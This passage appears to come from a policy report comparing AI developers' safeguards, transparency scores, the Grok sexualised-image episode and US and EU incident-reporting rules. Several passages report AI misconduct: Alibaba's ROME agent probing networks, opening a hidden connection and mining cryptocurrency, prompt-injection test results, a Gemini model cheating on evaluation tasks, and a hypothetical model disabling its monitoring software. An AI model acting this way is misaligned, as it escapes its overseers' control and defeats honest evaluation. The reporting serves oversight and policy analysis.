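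Anthropic and OpenAI both have entries in most rows, but they publish different material. Anthropic has explained how it groups conversations and summarises accounts, while OpenAI mostly publishes cases. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, lists nine OpenAI reports on misuse that the company disrupted between February 2024 and February 2026. Such cases show that a company can catch particular groups misusing its models, but not what share of those groups it catches.

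Google gives deployers detailed advice and publishes cases of attackers using Gemini, but it does not appear to publish an equivalent of Anthropic's half-yearly count of bans. Sources disagree about Meta's bug bounty. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that any vulnerability programme it runs excludes jailbreaks. They could both be right if Meta pays for reports of some dangerous behaviour but not for general jailbreak techniques.

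### Mistral and the Chinese developers

The institute found no public bug bounty at Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and none of the four had published a safety framework. Z.ai was the only one of the four to answer the institute's questionnaire.

Chinese law covers some matters that a developer might otherwise explain in its own policy. China's rules on generative AI prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping inputs that identify a user, and users can ask providers to delete their data. Rules on synthetic media require providers to keep system logs and mark what their models generate. Under a 2025 standard, every generated file must carry hidden data with the provider's name or code and a unique content number. An investigator who finds a fake video could use that number to trace the video to the provider, unless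 someone has illegally removed the number.

Outsiders have few ways to see what DeepSeek and Alibaba actually do to meet these rules. In 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including login tokens and chat prompts, which shows that DeepSeek kept at least some chats in readable form. DeepSeek had no public security contact, so the researchers emailed many addresses and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek secured the database within about 30 minutes but never replied. Retaining logs carries a risk, because the logs that help a developer find misuse are also valuable to thieves.

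Alibaba has published an unusually frank account of how its ROME agent began probing internal networks during a routine training run, without being instructed to. The agent also opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed it, and they then found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular training episodes. The account is useful evidence about Alibaba's internal systems, but customers of its Qwen models still can't tell how the company monitors them.

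### After a developer releases the weights

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their most capable models without tamper-resistant protections, according to the Future of Life Institute. These developers' safeguards programmes therefore cover only the copies they run themselves. Alibaba, Google and OpenAI release the weights of smaller or older models and keep their strongest ones on their own systems.

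The difference between hosted and downloaded models matters most when a customer retrains one. Google lets customers fine-tune some Gemini models on its own platform, where its safety measures stay in place, but a downloaded model doesn't have that protection.

After release, a developer can still publish a corrected version, warn the companies that host the model, and supply separate classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard. If the licence lists forbidden uses, the developer can also take legal action against a company that openly breaks it. All of these measures depend on other people, and a criminal can keep using the old version.

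If the tutoring company stops using a developer's API and runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it takes on most of the work.

| Task | Developer's API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Check prompts and answers | Developer, plus the deployer's own filters | Host |
| Notice misuse spread over weeks | Developer if it keeps records; deployer from its own logs | Host |
| Suspend a user | Deployer; the developer can block an identifier or the whole account | Host |
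| Repair a jailbreak | Developer, for all customers at once | Developer may publish a new version; each host has to install it |
| Report apparent CSAM under US law | Developer and deployer, each for what it knows of | Host |

If the company rents the model from a cloud host instead, the host may do some of this work, but the company has to check the terms for each model. For instance, Amazon's rules on flagged traffic for OpenAI's models on Bedrock exclude certain open-weight ones.

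The model itself may also be easier to manipulate. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that tested leading models as agents. One test hid malicious instructions in material the agent had to read. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about one attempt in six would work against Nemotron and about one in 650 against Gemini. A tutoring agent that reads parents' emails would eventually encounter such instructions, so a host that chooses a vulnerable model has to limit what the agent can do.

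### Grok's sexualised images

xAI had far more control over Grok, its own chatbot, when people used it in January 2026 to make sexualised images of real people. Many of them did so on X, the social network under the same ownership. The companies could see the photo a user uploaded, the instruction, the finished image and the account.

Over one 24-hour period, Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X, according to press reports collected by the Future of Life Institute. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. In March, three teenagers filed a class action against xAI, alleging that Grok's image generator had used photos of them to produce and distribute child sexual abuse material.

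X first responded on January 4 by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 15 it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Journalists then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them publicly on X.

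xAI hasn't explained which checks were running, but the results suggest what was missing. Hash matching can't catch ordinary holiday photos or newly altered images, so the system needed a check on the request and the photo together, and another on the finished image before anyone saw it. If such checks existed, they let through thousands of images an hour.

Punishing users afterwards was a poor substitute. At a rate of 6,700 images an hour, one day's output would take a reviewer almost 450 hours to check at ten seconds per image. By then, an image might already have been on a public page. The person harmed was usually not the user, so users had little reason to report an image, and many victims may not have known it existed.

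A simple count of requests to undress people in photos could have revealed the problem, because a large rise is easy to recognise. Someone with authority could then have switched off image editing while engineers built a better check. Anthropic prepared a similar off switch for its computer use tool before launch.

The January 15 repair also covered one route into the model and left another open. A developer that changes a rule for one product has to test every other product that can do the same thing. xAI gave outside researchers little encouragement to find the gap. Its bug bounty paid $7,500 to $20,000 for critical security flaws, such as a way to read another user's messages, according to averages from May 2025. The bounty excluded the model's behaviour, so someone who found that Grok would undress a child in a photo could not claim a reward.

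Regulators acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on January 26. As a social network, X has duties to deal with illegal material that people share there. Rules of this kind are harder to apply to an image that someone makes in a separate app and sends privately.

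### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms in its Summer 2026 index, partly because of these images. The index, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and answers to a questionnaire until June 3. Seven outside experts then awarded letter grades. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0.

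The next table shows the overall result, two of the six area grades and two of the test results that reviewers saw. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, and 1 is the best score. The last column covers hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. The institute calls the figure a refusal rate but treats lower numbers as better, so it is evidently the share of questions that the model answered.

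| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing | HarmBench | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | 0.94 | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B- | 0.99 | 84.0% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | Not available | Not available |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | D | 0.80 | 98.4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | D | 0.99 | 99.5% |
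| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | 0.91 | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | 0.68 | 100% |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | 0.47 | 100% |

Alibaba's model ties with OpenAI's for the best HarmBench score, but the company gets a D- overall, largely because it discloses little. xAI's model resisted jailbreaks better than Google's and answered far fewer hazardous virology questions. Both tests use text, so neither revealed the problems with Grok's images.

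The virology column also shows that testing a model can differ greatly from testing a developer's whole programme. OpenAI's model answered 84% of the questions, although the company runs biology classifiers and can cut off users who keep asking dangerous questions. A benchmark that sends each question once may never trigger those account-level measures.

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results. Most of the others depend on what companies publish or tell the institute, which says it can't verify their claims and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. No indicator measures how quickly a developer notices misuse or how often it bans an innocent customer.

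xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition and also failed to answer the questionnaire for the first time. Its new grades may therefore reflect a lack of information as well as worse conduct. The June 3 cut-off also means that the grades take no account of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing or most of the verified access schemes in their present form. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

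### What the transparency index measures

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose. Its newest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, the model itself, and the model's distribution and use. The indicators most relevant to safeguards are in the last group, which includes data on usage, measurement of a model's effects after release, and accountability. US companies did better than others mainly because of their scores in this group.

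IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI shared no information about its models' risks or how it reduces them. This was before the Grok scandal, and the lack of disclosure might have prompted a deployer to ask questions.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this overstates the decline in disclosure. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and averaged under 22. Without them, the average would be about 50. Some companies had also left since 2024, and the researchers had made several indicators harder to meet. The newcomers can't explain the large drops at Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37.

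Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports for their own transparency scores, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, among them Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and may have missed some of what those companies had published, though they used an AI agent to search for overlooked material. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.

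A company can publish its models' weights without being open about its safeguards. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight others, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Researchers can download an open-weight model and test its refusals without the developer's permission, but they can't learn from it how many accounts the developer bans in its own app.

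As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, a model can perform well even if its developer discloses little, and vice versa. Gray Swan's tracker comes closer to measuring performance, though it tests only models and not the staff and systems around them. Its rankings also depend heavily on the test. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to manipulate with hidden instructions, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of the tasks designed to reveal cheating, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A deployer therefore needs results for the exact model and the risk it cares about. Gray Swan says it funds the public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

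### What the law requires developers to report

Developers can decline to answer a questionnaire or withdraw a promise. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a durable replacement. Several laws now require different companies to provide some of the same information.

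| Rule | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Look for serious incidents, let users and deployers report them, and notify authorities | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| EU Digital Services Act | Publish moderation figures in a standard format | Periodically |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
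| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits | From 2028 |

The EU code has the most detailed rules on monitoring for incidents. A company that signs it must follow media reports, research and incident databases as well as its own logs. After the initial report, it must update the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The company must keep the records for at least five years.

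Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties, and Meta declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The code isn't binding, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so Meta has to show this another way. The reports go to the authorities, so regulators may be able to compare programmes long before customers can. Mistral, for example, may be giving a regulator information it has never published.

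The California and New York laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and narrowly. It covers four events:

- a theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

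Grok's images don't fit any of these categories, even though xAI's safeguards plainly failed. The Tumbler Ridge shooting probably doesn't fit either, because "catastrophic" in these laws means harm on a much larger scale. Two developers could both go years without filing a report under these laws, even if one was much less effective than the other at handling fraud, stalking and child abuse.

For incidents that do qualify, New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than California. If a developer's staff established on March 1, 2027 that a model had been disabling the software that monitors it, New York would require a report by March 4 and California by March 16. New York's 72-hour period can also start before the investigation ends, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that operates in both states would do best to design its procedure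 around New York's limit.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53, sets out its procedure for handling incidents. An "AI Incident Commander" receives possible incidents and assembles a team of specialists to assess them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. SB 53 applies to OpenAI regardless, but without a written procedure, staff could lose part of the 15 days the law allows for reporting while they decide whom to tell.

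### Standard forms for everyday moderation

The DSA covers the everyday violations that the state laws leave out. Companies must publish how they found illegal content and breaches of their terms, what they did about them, and how users challenged their decisions. They all use the same machine-readable form, so the figures should be easy to compare.

The forms suit some services badly. Anthropic notes that the format isn't always suitable for Claude.ai, and its report covers only part of that service for eight months of 2025. OpenAI's report covers the whole year for ChatGPT, its search feature, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and the first version of its Sora video generator. Neither report covers API traffic from deployers' products. If Anthropic reported fewer violations than OpenAI, a reader couldn't tell whether Claude had fewer abusers or Anthropic's report just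 covered less use over a shorter period.

Counting methods can also make the figures misleading. OpenAI's figures on user reports keep the category the user chose, even when its staff find a different violation. For the time taken to act, OpenAI calculates the median for each subcategory and then takes the median of those, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of one hour and another had two reports with a median of 99 hours, the category's figure would be 50 hours, although the median across all the reports would be about one hour. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable across services.

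### Audits and court cases

An auditor could check such figures by re-examining a random sample of bans. Almost no company obtains an independent review of its safety evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of the outsiders who test their models. Illinois's audits could begin to change this in 2028, but their usefulness for comparing safeguards programmes will depend on their scope. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own catastrophic-risk framework would learn little about wrongful bans or ignored reports of abuse.

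Some outside scrutiny may come sooner. *AI #197* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. A federal system could spare developers from following a different deadline in each state, but it might define incidents as narrowly as the state laws do.

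Courts can make companies disclose information that no reporting law covers. In New Mexico's case against Meta, filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual conversations despite warnings from his safety staff. Meta called the state's account selective and inaccurate. A jury later found the company liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using the New Mexico case as a model. If the OpenAI case reaches the same stage, the public may see what the company's staff wrote about its safeguards for teenagers, while most of its competitors' internal records stay private.
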